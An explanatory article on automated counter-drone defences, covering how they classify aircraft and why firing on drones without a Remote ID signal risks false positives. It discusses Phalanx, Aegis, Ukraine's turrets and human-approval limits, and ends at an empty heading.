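# Automated drone defences that fire on unidentified aircraft: false positives and autonomous lethal force

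## How a drone defence decides what to shoot

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and a weapon or jammer to find and stop drones. Armies use these systems around bases, ships and convoys, and police and security agencies use them around airports, prisons and stadiums. They exist because engineers designed older air defences for large, fast aircraft, and a small drone hovering at treetop height can get past them. *Counter-Drone Systems* (Holland Michel, 2019) counted 537 products on the market, compared with a dozen in a survey four years earlier. Fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East has since raised demand further. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* puts the price of a layered defence for a single US base at about $74 million.

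Most of what flies near a base or a stadium has no hostile purpose, so a person or software has to classify each detected object before a weapon fires. One way to do this is with an identification rule, which bases the decision to fire on whether an aircraft sends a valid identity signal or matches a known flight. An aircraft that fails this test is called non-compliant. Most of the problems with such rules arise because they disregard why the aircraft failed and what its operator intended.

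### From first echo to final check

A drone defence must first detect an aircraft, and the sensors that can do this have different limits. Radar sends out radio pulses and measures their reflections, so it works even against a drone that transmits nothing. The Congressional Budget Office conservatively puts its range against small drones at about six miles. Radio receivers pick up the link between a drone and its operator from about two and a half miles and can help locate the operator, but they don't work against a drone that flies a programmed route or trails a fibre-optic cable. Cameras can show rotors, wings or a bomb at up to two miles in good light. Microphones pick up motor noise, usually within a few hundred metres, but a busy street can drown it out.

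Software then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one moving object. A track may come from a drone, a bird or a false echo. Classification is the attempt to find out which, usually by pointing a camera at the spot where the radar detected something.

Say the camera shows a quadcopter. Identification comes next: whose is it? The camera is not much help here, since both sides in a war may fly the same model, and so may a wedding photographer. (Usage varies. Dominicus, in *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, a paper on the work of a NATO research group, uses "identification" for naming the exact make and model. In air defence the word normally means telling friend from foe, and that is the sense that matters for a decision to fire.)

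Threat assessment is the judgement of what the drone is about to do. Heading, speed and a visible payload are evidence, but no sensor measures intent. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) divides the decision that follows into whether to engage and by what method. Rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire and on what evidence, govern both. Not firing is often the better choice. At the 2019 Super Bowl, according to Holland Michel, the federal team guarding the stadium found that it could usually locate the drone's operator and ask them to stop.

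If the answer is to fire, the other sensors keep following the object in case the shot misses. Somebody then checks what fell, whether it carried explosives, and who was flying it. The defender doesn't know for certain whether the earlier answers were right until this check is done.

Official summaries of the chain are shorter. Nieberg (2026), in *Military publishes handbook*, describes a Pentagon guide with four steps, in which troops detect a drone, track and identify it as hostile or friendly, defeat it, and report it. The word "identify" covers three separate questions here: what the object is, whose it is, and what it is going to do. A defender can get one of them right and another badly wrong.

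### Signals of identity

The U.S. Army uses two methods to identify a flying object. Positive identification relies on evidence from the object itself, while procedural identification relies on whether its corridor, height, heading and timing are right. The Army prefers positive identification but expects units to use some mixture of the two.

The strongest evidence that an aircraft is friendly is a valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A radar site sends a coded radio signal, and equipment aboard a friendly military aircraft automatically uses a secret key to work out and send the correct reply. An enemy without the key cannot easily produce that reply. Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends, so the lack of a valid reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile.

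Civil aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies to radar or broadcasts identity and position. The radar signal that triggers a reply follows a public standard, and the reply contains no secret. With ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), the aircraft broadcasts its identity and its position from a satellite receiver about once a second, without needing a radar signal to prompt it. Remote ID is a similar system for drones, a short-range Bluetooth or Wi-Fi broadcast that gives the drone's identity, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. Anyone with a suitable phone can read it.

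A filed flight plan is a notice of route and timing that the operator gives to air traffic control before the flight. A defender can compare an aircraft's track against the plan, but an aircraft that leaves two hours late may not match it.

Only IFF works as a password. Transponders, ADS-B and Remote ID transmit an identity without proving it, so they are adequate when operators are honest but weak evidence otherwise. Even a genuine identity doesn't reveal the operator's purpose, since a thief who attacks with a stolen drone may well be broadcasting its lawful owner's registration. Friendly drones may also lack either kind of identification. The U.S. Army notes that many have no IFF and some are identical to the enemy's.

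### The rule as a procedure

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (2021), a military research centre in Germany that advises NATO, saw what compulsory drone broadcasts would make possible. Once the law required them, any drone without a signal "could be classified as potentially hostile". The Centre stopped at classification. An identification rule goes on to the weapon, and written out in full it might run like this:

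1. Check whether the object is inside the protected zone or heading for it. If not, go on tracking it. (Commanders draw the zone and choose the hours when the rule applies, so people have shaped this step even if nobody is on duty.)
2. Check for a valid identity signal. If one has arrived, hold fire.
3. Compare the track with filed flight plans and friendly missions. If it matches one, hold fire. (An operator may have to telephone air traffic control here, or look at the camera picture.)
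4. Warn the aircraft by radio or light, or by reaching the drone's operator. (A person or the software may do this.)
5. Wait a fixed time for a signal, a reply or a change of course.
6. Fire. (An operator may have to approve the shot, or may have the power to cancel it.)

Nothing in this procedure tests whether the object is hostile. The system fires if it finds no reason not to. The warning helps only if someone can receive it, such as a pilot on the right frequency or an operator whom the defenders can find in time, so a balloon will always fail that step.

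Soldiers already work under a version of this rule. The U.S. Army manual lists three "weapon control statuses". Under "weapons free", troops engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they engage only drones that they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. The first two treat known friends and known enemies alike. They differ over the unknowns, which "weapons free" makes into targets and "weapons tight" leaves alone. (The wording is that of the 2023 edition; a newer one appeared in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*.)

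### Where a person can step in

A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each shot, and "on the loop" if the system can fire without approval while a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. This mode keeps a human on the loop only if the operator is paying attention and has time to intervene. An operator who is watching the screen and has ten seconds to press a button is on the loop, but one who has only one second, or has gone to answer a telephone, is not.

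In an example from Holland Michel, a security team can identify drones at 750 metres, and one approaches a crowd at 15 metres per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model. The team has less than 50 seconds to choose a response. Calls to air traffic control and the rule's waiting period take up part of that time.

This is the main practical argument for automation, and official guidance on it is cautious. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* summarises a 2026 handbook from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, which confines artificial intelligence to sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies. AI "does not counter drones. People do", the task force writes, though it expects to allow more autonomy in combat than at home. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes a December 2025 policy that gives commanders on the ground discretion to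 act against drones inside the United States.

Human approval adds evidence only when the operator knows something that the identification rule leaves out, such as what a camera shows or that a film crew is working nearby. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "unknown, no reply" and presses the button is applying the rule by hand.

### What silence can mean

A missing signal may mean that an attacker switched the radio off or never fitted one. It may also result from a fault, such as a dead transponder or the wrong IFF key loaded on a military aircraft. Or the aircraft may be exempt. In the United States, some gliders and old light aircraft are allowed to fly without transponders in much of the airspace, and recreational drones under 250 grams don't need Remote ID. A friendly crew on a secret mission may also stop transmitting so that the enemy can't track it.

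Sometimes an aircraft is transmitting correctly but the defence doesn't receive the signal, because a hill blocks it, other transmitters drown it out, or someone has set up the receiver wrongly. The defender's own jammer can also drown out the signal, since Remote ID shares a frequency band with many drones' control links. A detection may also be a bird, a balloon or a false echo, which has no radio.

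All of these look the same at the receiver, and the uncertainty can last. In December 2023, according to the task force's handbook, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Langley air base in Virginia. The base had to move its F-22 fighters before officials could establish what was flying or who was flying it. The opposite error nearly happened at the 2019 Super Bowl, where by one official's account the FBI's counter-drone team was "seconds away" from stopping a drone that turned out to belong to an authorised filming service. People made that decision, based on a camera-carrying drone over a stadium that could have belonged to either a film crew or an intruder.

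### Two errors and the base rate

A false positive is a harmless or friendly object that the defender treats as hostile, and a false negative is a hostile object treated as harmless or friendly. Dominicus uses the terms only for detection, where a false positive is an alarm set off by a bird or by nothing, and a false negative is a drone that the sensors miss. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Dominicus's preferred design allows for this tradeoff by running the radar at high sensitivity, so that it misses very little, and then using a second sensor to filter out the false alarms.

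The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all objects in the airspace that are hostile. For example, a hypothetical rule might flag 99% of hostile objects and 2% of harmless ones. Over a quiet town where one object in a thousand is hostile, the rule would almost certainly flag that one, along with about 20 of the 999 harmless ones, so about 20 of every 21 flagged objects would be harmless. During a mass raid in which half of a thousand objects are hostile, the same rule would flag about 495 hostile objects and 10 harmless ones, so about 98% of the flagged objects would be hostile.

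If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of hostile objects that the rule flags and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, the share of flagged objects that are hostile is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). For an identification rule, *f* is largely the share of harmless traffic that appears without a valid signal or a matching flight plan. The case for such rules is strongest where the law makes nearly every lawful drone broadcast, because *f* is then lower and a missing signal is better evidence that a drone is hostile. Dominicus points out that drones which ignore the regulations then stand out. Birds don't broadcast, so the rule also needs classification good enough to remove them first.

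### The price of a wrong target

The harm from a false positive depends on the weapon, and can range from an inconvenience that calls for an apology to the deaths of everyone aboard a passenger plane. Jamming a drone's control link usually makes it hover, land or fly home, and a lawful owner may get it back undamaged, although some drones crash. Jamming satellite navigation is riskier because it affects every receiver nearby, including those of aircraft using an airport. A net can bring a drone down largely intact, but the launcher must be within about 300 feet of it, and an attacking drone that close may already have reached its target.

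Guns, lasers and missiles leave less room to correct a mistake. Bullets that miss fall back to the ground. A laser beam that misses keeps going and, according to the Congressional Budget Office, could blind a person or damage a satellite. The Office rates the risk of collateral damage from missiles as high when civilians or troops are nearby. In 2017, one force fired a Patriot missile, which was built to destroy much larger targets, at a quadcopter. If the target had been a jet misidentified as a drone, the missile would have killed the crew.

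Dominicus suggests that full automation may sometimes be acceptable because the target is "an inanimate object", and asks for human judgement where the weapon could harm people. But the conclusion that nobody is aboard comes from the classification step and is only as reliable as that step. Even when it is correct, there may be people below the aircraft. A hostile drone can be carrying explosives or a chemical agent, and the Joint Air Power Competence Centre warns that defenders may have to steer it away from civilians before they stop it.

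## Weapons that can fire without an operator's command

In 1980, the U.S. Navy first installed an anti-missile gun that can find a target and fire at it by itself, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. Some warships have carried such guns ever since. Drones are mostly slower than missiles, far more numerous, and look much more like things that nobody should shoot, so the reasons for trusting these guns only partly apply to weapons that fire on drones.

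### Automatic defences on warships

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for targets that get past a ship's longer-range defences. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file, *MK 15*, it can automatically search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, then assess whether the target has been destroyed. An older Defense Department page, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists ceasing fire as automatic. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about 20 seconds. A version that first went to sea in 1999 has an extra optical sensor that lets it also engage helicopters, small boats and drones.

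According to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), the Navy automated the gun because people react too slowly to stop a threat seconds from impact. The Navy has also adapted the gun for use on land, as Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM). C-RAM's original targets are fairly easy to classify because a mortar shell follows a ballistic arc and no friendly aircraft flies like that.

Aegis works on a larger scale, linking a ship's radars, computers and missiles. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a U.S. Army War College monograph, describes how people and machines share the work in such defences. The crew picks a mode and sets the conditions under which the system may engage, such as only fast objects approaching from one direction. In certain modes, the system fires at whatever meets those conditions unless an operator overrides it before launch. Usually nothing meets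 them, and the crew eventually switches back to a mode that requires approval or turns the system off. The Patriot missile system can also fire without a person approving each shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, points out that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then code, so engineers can trace afterwards why one of them fired.

Deveraux gives two reasons why governments accepted this, despite accidents in which such systems killed friendly forces and civilians. A missile may leave only seconds between detection and impact, and observers believed that a human supervisor played a meaningful part in each engagement. He accepts the first reason but doubts the second. Operators who have used a system for a long time tend to assume that it is right (automation bias), and a few seconds is rarely long enough to find a mistake. He thinks the most important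 human judgement comes earlier, when people choose the settings, position the weapon and switch it on.

Missiles are also unusually easy to identify. Few harmless objects fly low and straight at a warship at close to the speed of sound, so a test based on speed and heading should produce fewer false positives with missiles than with drones. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at about the speed of a light aircraft, and a quadcopter can hover like a kestrel.

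### Ukraine's gun turrets

Russia launched 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. Many were Gerans, the Russian version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, which flies to its target and explodes. Ukraine doesn't have enough air-defence missiles to shoot them all down. One of its cheaper defences is Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine gun on a turret that rotates 360 degrees. Each turret costs about $150,000, roughly as much as one jet-powered Geran, and the developers estimate a city needs 10 to 30.

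The turret starts with the object's rough location from radar. Its camera then finds the object, and the software has to distinguish a Shahed from a bird. If the software classifies the object as a drone, it calculates the speed and course, allows for wind, and aims at the point where the bullets and the drone should meet. The machinery must be very precise, because a millimetre of play in a moving part can put the shot off by tens of metres at a distance.

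Accounts differ on whether an operator fires the turret. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, wrote in May 2025 that the turret detects, aims and shoots without human intervention, and UNITED24 Media described it that month as working "all on its own". By October 2026, UNITED24 Media was describing an operator who "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims. This could mean that the operator must approve each burst, or can only stop it. The turret seems to be capable of automatic fire, but it is uncertain whether the crews around Kyiv use it that way.

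It is also unclear how the turret avoids friendly aircraft. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, which removed most of the harmless traffic and so raised the share of aircraft that are hostile. The radar operators who supply the data may know which tracks are friendly. But Ukrainian helicopters and interceptor drones still fly, and software that can distinguish a Shahed from a bird can't necessarily distinguish a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one of similar shape.

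Ukraine has fielded the turrets. President Zelensky announced in early October 2026 that twelve were in place, and Farrell (2026), in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*, reported that the Air Force had confirmed they were beginning to hit jet-powered models. In Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*, the Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said the results had overcome his doubts that they could, but stressed that a machine gun has a short range. At the end of the month, the defence ministry said the turrets had shot down dozens of drones over Kyiv. It also credited turrets in a separate programme for private air-defence teams with more than 60 targets, but Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, noticed that the ministry had given the same figure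 two weeks earlier for all the private teams together. These counts of downed drones also don't show how often a turret aimed at something else.

Even a correct shot is dangerous to people nearby. The turrets stand close to the power plants and other sites they protect, and city officials have told residents to keep away from windows when they fire. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an Air Force reserve officer, explained why in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). He said the guns do not fire towards apartment blocks, but a drone's warhead can explode as the wreckage falls past the buildings.

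According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*, a smaller turret used at the front detects and tracks a drone and calculates its flight path by itself, and a human operator confirms the engagement by pressing one button. The turret also helps to protect troops from drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and that jammers can't stop.

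### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone rams an attacking drone or explodes beside it. A pilot typically flies it towards the target by video and selects the target on a screen. On some models, onboard software then steers the last stretch. This helps because the two aircraft close on each other very fast and the video link may break up during that stretch.

Deveraux's monograph distinguishes homing weapons, which strike a target or group of targets that a person has selected, from hunting weapons, which search an area and pick their own target. US policy classes homing weapons as semi-autonomous. An interceptor that homes only after its pilot has chosen the target is a homing weapon, so the pilot has identified the target, rightly or wrongly, before the software takes over. The software could still go wrong by switching to a different object, such as another Ukrainian interceptor chasing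 the same raid. The pilot can prevent that only if the link still works and the interceptor accepts an order to break off.

Remotely controlled interceptors are in service. Ukraine's defence ministry says it was the first in the world to introduce remote control of interceptors systematically, and that pilots have brought down targets from hundreds and even thousands of kilometres away. In this claim, the ministry does not distinguish between interceptions in which software flew the final approach and those in which the pilot did.

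### Lasers

On 25 November 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president's office, announced that a laser called Blysk had shot down a jet-powered Geran. Cook (2026) reports in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* that the military began using the laser at the start of the month and that its maker, Carmine Sky, says it has a range of up to one kilometre. The beam stays on one point of the drone until the parts inside overheat. The laser costs almost nothing to fire, but the equipment is expensive and works much less well in bad weather.

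Blysk was guarding a piece of critical infrastructure when it brought down the Geran, but Beskrestnov said that trials were continuing and that it was too early to discuss mass production, according to ForUA's *Український бойовий лазер уперше збив російський реактивний безпілотник* (2026). His claim of a "world first" holds only for jet-powered Gerans. Cazalet (2026) notes in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran* that a development version of Israel's Iron Beam laser had already been credited with downing about 40 Hezbollah drones in October 2024. Iron Beam's maker later released film of one interception, and the Israeli Air Force took delivery of the first finished system in December 2025.

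Cook does not report who or what gave Blysk the command to fire, or how its crew checks for friendly aircraft. Keeping a beam on one spot of a fast drone almost certainly requires automatic tracking, but a person could still control the trigger. A laser also gives that person a little longer to correct a mistake than a gun does, because the operator can switch off the beam while the target is still heating up but can't recall a bullet.

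### M-LIDS and American plans

The U.S. Army's main vehicle-mounted counter-drone system is the Mobile-Low, Slow, Small Unmanned Aircraft Integrated Defeat System (M-LIDS). It combines radar and jamming equipment with a cannon and the Coyote, a small interceptor missile. In May 2024 the Army sent M-LIDS to protect the temporary aid pier off Gaza, alongside C-RAM, which defended against rockets and mortar shells.

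Unlike a turret crew, the system's crews can jam a doubtful drone first and use the cannon only if it keeps coming. Under Army doctrine, soldiers and their commanders decide whether to engage, following the weapon control statuses and using a mixture of signals and flight paths to tell friend from foe. It is unclear whether the software could technically fire the cannon or launch a Coyote without a soldier's command. The Gaza deployment shows where the Army trusted the system to work, but it doesn't show how accurately the crews identified what they saw.

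American interest in more automation is growing, but much of it is still limited to trials and recommendations. *New AI System Enhances Counter-Drone Capabilities* (Macey, 2025) describes a demonstration by the defence companies L3Harris and Shield AI of software that finds drones by camera even when buildings or clouds partly hide them. The companies plan to add it to a counter-drone weapon called VAMPIRE. The software improves detection, and the demonstration did not involve automatic firing. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a paper on the Ukrainian turret, recommends that the Army adopt similar cheap automated guns, but notes their short range and trouble with bad weather. Deveraux proposes a more ambitious "drone bubble", in which large numbers of inexpensive drones would fly above ground troops to protect them.

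### Why drones strain human approval

A propeller-driven drone is slow enough that a crew with good radar has time to assess it, but drones seldom come alone. Russia can send hundreds in a night, and the crew may wait for hours before several arrive within a minute. Unlike machines, people get worse at watching a screen as the hours pass, which is one of the older military arguments for automating dull work. Fatigue also makes automation bias more likely, because agreeing with the software takes less effort than checking it. ARI argues that under such conditions supervision turns into rubber-stamping.

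Jet-powered drones leave the operator no spare time. Suppose a radar detects an attack drone 4 kilometres from a power station, and a turret beside the station can hit it from 1 kilometre. Turning the camera and locking on takes 3 seconds, and classifying the object takes 1 more. The operator needs 5 seconds to look at the picture and press the button. Telephoning to ask whether any friendly aircraft are nearby would take another 15.

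These distances and times are invented, except the 5 seconds, which ARI wants Congress to make the legal minimum for a human decision. ARI would exempt time-critical defences, which could well include these guns. The speeds are those Mezha gives for Sky Sentinel's targets. The last column is based on a raid in which each drone faces its own turret and one operator approves all the shots without telephoning anyone.

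| Speed of drone | Time until it is in range | Time left after a 9-second check | Time left after a 24-second check with the call | Drones one operator can approve before they come into range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km/h | 54 s | 45 s | 30 s | 10 |
| 400 km/h | 27 s | 18 s | 3 s | 4 |
| 800 km/h | 13.5 s | 4.5 s | 10.5 s too late | 1 |

One operator can approve a shot at a single drone in time even if it flies at 800 km/h. At that speed, however, there is no time for the telephone call, the only step that would tell the operator about a friendly aircraft that the camera can't distinguish from an enemy one. With more drones, the operator also runs out of time to approve each shot. If five drones arrive together at 400 km/h, the operator gets to the last one 2 seconds after it comes into range, and it needs only 9 seconds to cover the remaining kilometre. In automatic mode, every turret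 would be ready 4 seconds after detection, regardless of the number of drones.

This is a real advantage, but there are other ways to get it. If the radar detected the same drones at 8 kilometres, one operator could approve 11 shots instead of 4 at drones flying at 400 km/h. A second operator would also help. The crew could find out about friendly aircraft before the raid, or a commander could order those aircraft to stay out of the area, so that nobody has to telephone while the drones are approaching. These measures cost money or restrict friendly flying, and some drones will still appear late from behind a hill. How much automation a defence needs therefore depends partly on what it has spent on sensors and people.

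### Firing on a missing signal

No public document cited here shows a weapon in service that fires solely because an aircraft sends no valid identity signal. Such a weapon could still exist, because armed forces keep the detailed settings of their air defences secret, and a commander might be able to set up this rule on existing equipment without disclosing it. Official policy would not settle the matter either. The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that doesn't specify what evidence a weapon needs before it fires.

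The automatic weapons with the best public descriptions rely on evidence other than identity signals. The Navy's fact file on Phalanx lists evaluation among the gun's automatic functions but does not mention an identity signal, and the accounts of Sky Sentinel emphasise radar data and camera images. A weapon that works this way won't attack an aircraft merely for sending no signal, but a valid signal won't protect an aircraft either unless somebody passes the information to the gun or its crew. A rule based on identity signals could therefore be an improvement for a friendly pilot whose transponder is working.

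A commander can get much the same result as a signal-only rule by closing a zone to all friendly flights and switching the weapon to automatic. The weapon then treats every aircraft in the zone as unidentified, so it needs no receiver. The safety of friendly aircraft depends on whether their crews heard about the closure and stayed out. Checking identity instead would require a signal that nearly all friendly aircraft send and that the defence can read in a few seconds. Military aircraft have IFF for this, but most small drones don't. The signal that the law most often requires small drones to send is Remote ID.

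## Remote ID as a test for firing

The simplest identification rule in civil airspace would treat every drone that doesn't broadcast Remote ID as hostile. Most drones in the United States have had to broadcast it since September 2023, partly for security reasons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the regulation that introduced the requirement, that officials could use the information to "distinguish compliant airspace users from those potentially posing a safety or security risk".

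A drone is "silent" here if the defence receives no Remote ID from it, for whatever reason. Firing on every silent drone would ignore the word "potentially". Whether silence is good evidence of hostility depends on how many harmless drones are also silent.

### What a drone must broadcast

The American rule is Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Operators can comply by flying a "standard" drone with Remote ID built in, or by attaching a broadcast module to an older or home-made drone. They can also fly without Remote ID inside an FAA-recognized identification area, such as a model-aircraft club's field, if they keep the drone in sight.

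A standard Remote ID drone broadcasts its identity, position, altitude and velocity, the position and altitude of its control station, the time, and whether it has an emergency. The identity is either a serial number or a session ID, which gives the operator more privacy. A broadcast module transmits less. According to the eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*, it gives the take-off point instead of the control station's position, so the location will be wrong for an operator who has walked away. The serial number belongs to the module, which an owner can move from one drone to another.

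A drone must broadcast Remote ID messages at least once a second. The position it reports must be accurate to within 100 feet and the altitude to within 150 feet.

The FAA left the radio format to industry. ASTM International, a standards body, publishes F3411, which defines the data fields and how to send them by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. A second standard, F3586, builds on F3411, and the FAA accepts it, with some caveats, as a way to comply with Part 89 (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2023, *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Architecture*). F3411 also covers sending the same data over the internet. The FAA proposed requiring internet transmission too but dropped the proposal, so a defence generally needs its own receiver within radio range.

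An automated defence system can't rely on transponders to identify small drones either. The FAA bars most small drones from using transponders or ADS-B, because large numbers of drones could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use.

According to *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022), the ASTM committee behind F3411 saw identification mainly as a way to hold operators accountable afterwards, so it did not design the standard for split-second decisions. It left collision avoidance out of scope, and aviation standards bodies generally demand more reliability from safety systems than from security ones. A signal used to decide whether a weapon fires would presumably need to be at least as reliable as one used to prevent collisions.

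### How far the signal reaches

The best public field data on Remote ID come from *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study for the FAA by ASSURE, a university research alliance. The researchers placed seven receivers at five sites in Indiana and Florida and collected broadcasts from November 2023 to November 2024. Two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile of the receiver, and more than 99.5% came from within 10 miles.

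These percentages show where the detected drones were, which depends partly on where people like to fly. They don't show the chance of receiving a drone at a given distance, and the researchers did not fly a drone at known distances to measure it. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers, estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles in towns and suburbs and 7 in the countryside. Card and colleagues give a much lower figure of up to about 1 kilometre. Part 89 sets no minimum range or transmitter power, and ASSURE noticed wide differences between manufacturers.

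Radar may therefore detect a drone well before a receiver can pick up its identity. Suppose radar detects a drone at six miles, the receiver works out to one mile, and the drone flies straight towards the base at 15 metres per second. The drone will appear silent for about nine minutes, even if it is broadcasting correctly. A rule that starts timing the silence at first detection would fail every lawful drone on that course. Starting the timer when the drone comes within receiver range avoids this error, but leaves less than two minutes before the drone reaches the base.

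### Lawful reasons for silence

Part 89 applies to drones that are registered or must be, so recreational drones under 250 grams are exempt. But according to the industry publication Autonomy Global (2024), drones flown commercially under Part 107, the FAA's main rules for small drones, need Remote ID whatever their weight.

The same drone can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on why somebody is flying it. Tests by SkySafe, a drone-detection company, found that DJI's Mini 3 and Mini 4 Pro stopped broadcasting Remote ID after a firmware update if they carried the standard battery, which keeps them under 250 grams (DroneDJ, 2024). A hobbyist may fly one without broadcasting, but an estate agent who uses it to photograph a house for sale is breaking the rule. The defender receives no Remote ID signal in either case, and neither person is attacking anybody.

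Some government drones deliberately fly without broadcasting Remote ID. Rupprecht Law, the site of an American aviation lawyer, explains that the FAA can quickly authorise government bodies to stop broadcasting for national defence, homeland security, intelligence or police work. Police might need this when watching a suspect, who could otherwise read the drone's broadcast on a phone. Such flights are likely near the events and buildings that drone defences protect, and unless the agencies coordinate, the defence's operators will see an unidentified drone. The FAA can also authorise flights without Remote ID for aeronautical research.

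If a drone's Remote ID breaks down in flight and stops broadcasting, the eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* requires the pilot to land "as soon as practicable". A drone without a signal may therefore be landing lawfully, and a defence that fires as soon as the signal disappears gives the pilot no time to comply.

### How many drones comply

Nobody seems to know what share of American drone flights take place without a Remote ID broadcast. The closest national figures are the registration counts that ASSURE obtained from the FAA in April 2025. Remote ID equipment was listed on 207,665 of 415,095 Part 107 registrations (50%) and 139,166 of 456,169 recreational registrations (31%). About 60% of all these registrations listed none.

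That does not mean 60% of flights lack a Remote ID signal. Some registered drones are never flown, others fly only at exempt sites, and a recreational owner can put several drones under one registration. People who fly often may also be more likely to own newer drones with Remote ID built in. But registered equipment can be broken or switched off, and the figures leave out people who never registered.

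ASSURE's receivers detected only drones that were broadcasting Remote ID, so they could not show what share of flights went without it. They recorded more than 6,300 flights, but the researchers had no count of the flights the receivers missed. Measuring that share would take a second sensor, such as radar with a camera, that detects drones whether or not they broadcast. ASSURE knew of no formal audit of Remote ID's performance. ASSURE's follow-up study, *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)*, combines more kinds of data, but the summary of its first year mentions problems with data quality and does not give the share of flights without a broadcast.

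Compliance can be very poor in narrower groups. Rupprecht Law checked registered aircraft from DJI, Talos, EA Vision and XAG, and found that 4,612, or 62%, appeared non-compliant. Few owners of drones without built-in Remote ID seemed to have added a module. The lawyer who did the count thinks many of these operators don't know about the requirement.

Software that accepts only correctly formatted identifiers would reject some drones that do broadcast Remote ID. SkySafe found that 43% of the Parrot drones whose signals it received were sending identifiers in a non-compliant format, because Parrot had based its system on an older French standard.

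Some of this may improve as people replace old drones. The FAA held off enforcing the rule until March 2024, partly because modules were hard to buy. But Card and colleagues illustrate how high the standard for a useful system is by asking how little car licence plates would be worth if only 90% of cars displayed them. Those plates would still help a police officer trace a car, but a weapon that fired on cars without plates would fire on one car in ten.

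### Europe and Britain

Remote ID broadcasts in the European Union contain the operator's registration number as well as the drone's serial number. They also give the pilot's position, or the take-off point if the pilot's position is unavailable. The EU is developing U-space, a set of digital traffic services in which drones identify themselves over a network as well as by radio. Where this works, a defender could in principle look up a drone that is out of radio range.

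Britain is phasing in its Remote ID requirement. Since 1 January 2026, some operators have had to fly with Remote ID switched on, depending on their drone's class mark, a label that shows which technical requirements the drone meets. Two drones that look alike on camera may be subject to different rules, so a missing signal is weaker evidence against a drone in Britain than it would be under a universal requirement.

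### False identities and signed ones

A hostile drone can also pass the Remote ID test. Card and colleagues write that under F3411 even a drone's identity can be "merely an unsubstantiated claim". The drone also reports its own position, so a message may be wrong because of a fault, a settings mistake or deliberate falsification. A defence that fires only on silent drones would not fire on a hostile drone broadcasting a believable false identity. False messages could also make a receiver display a drone that isn't there.

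Comparing the broadcast position with a radar track catches some of these errors. It works less well when several drones fly close together, because it may be hard to match each message to the right drone even if they all report their positions accurately.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has developed a stronger check called the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). The drone signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The drone's identifier is calculated from the public key, so someone who copies the identifier can't produce valid signatures without the private key. A registry also signs a statement that it has registered the identifier. A receiver that already holds the registry's public key can check both signatures without an internet connection.

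*DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, IETF, June 2024) sets out message formats for authenticating broadcast Remote ID. DRIP's requirements aim to give intended users, including defenders, information good enough to justify immediate action, such as triggering a counter-drone system, contacting the operator or deciding that a drone needs no further attention.

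A valid signature shows only that someone with the right key sent the message. The position in the message could still be wrong, someone other than the owner could be controlling the drone, or the owner could mean harm. ASSURE's Remote ID data include the track of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. The drone was identifying itself, and signing its messages would not have prevented the collision.

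Signatures also don't help a lawful drone that broadcasts nothing. They could make matters worse if a defence stopped accepting unsigned broadcasts, because every older drone without DRIP would then fail the test. Signatures are better used to recognise known friends. Card and colleagues note that an organisation can fit DRIP to its own aircraft, and ask its allies to do the same, without waiting for everyone else to adopt it. The defence can then hold fire on drones with a trusted signature and use other evidence to decide about the rest, much as armies do with IFF.

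### What silence is worth as evidence

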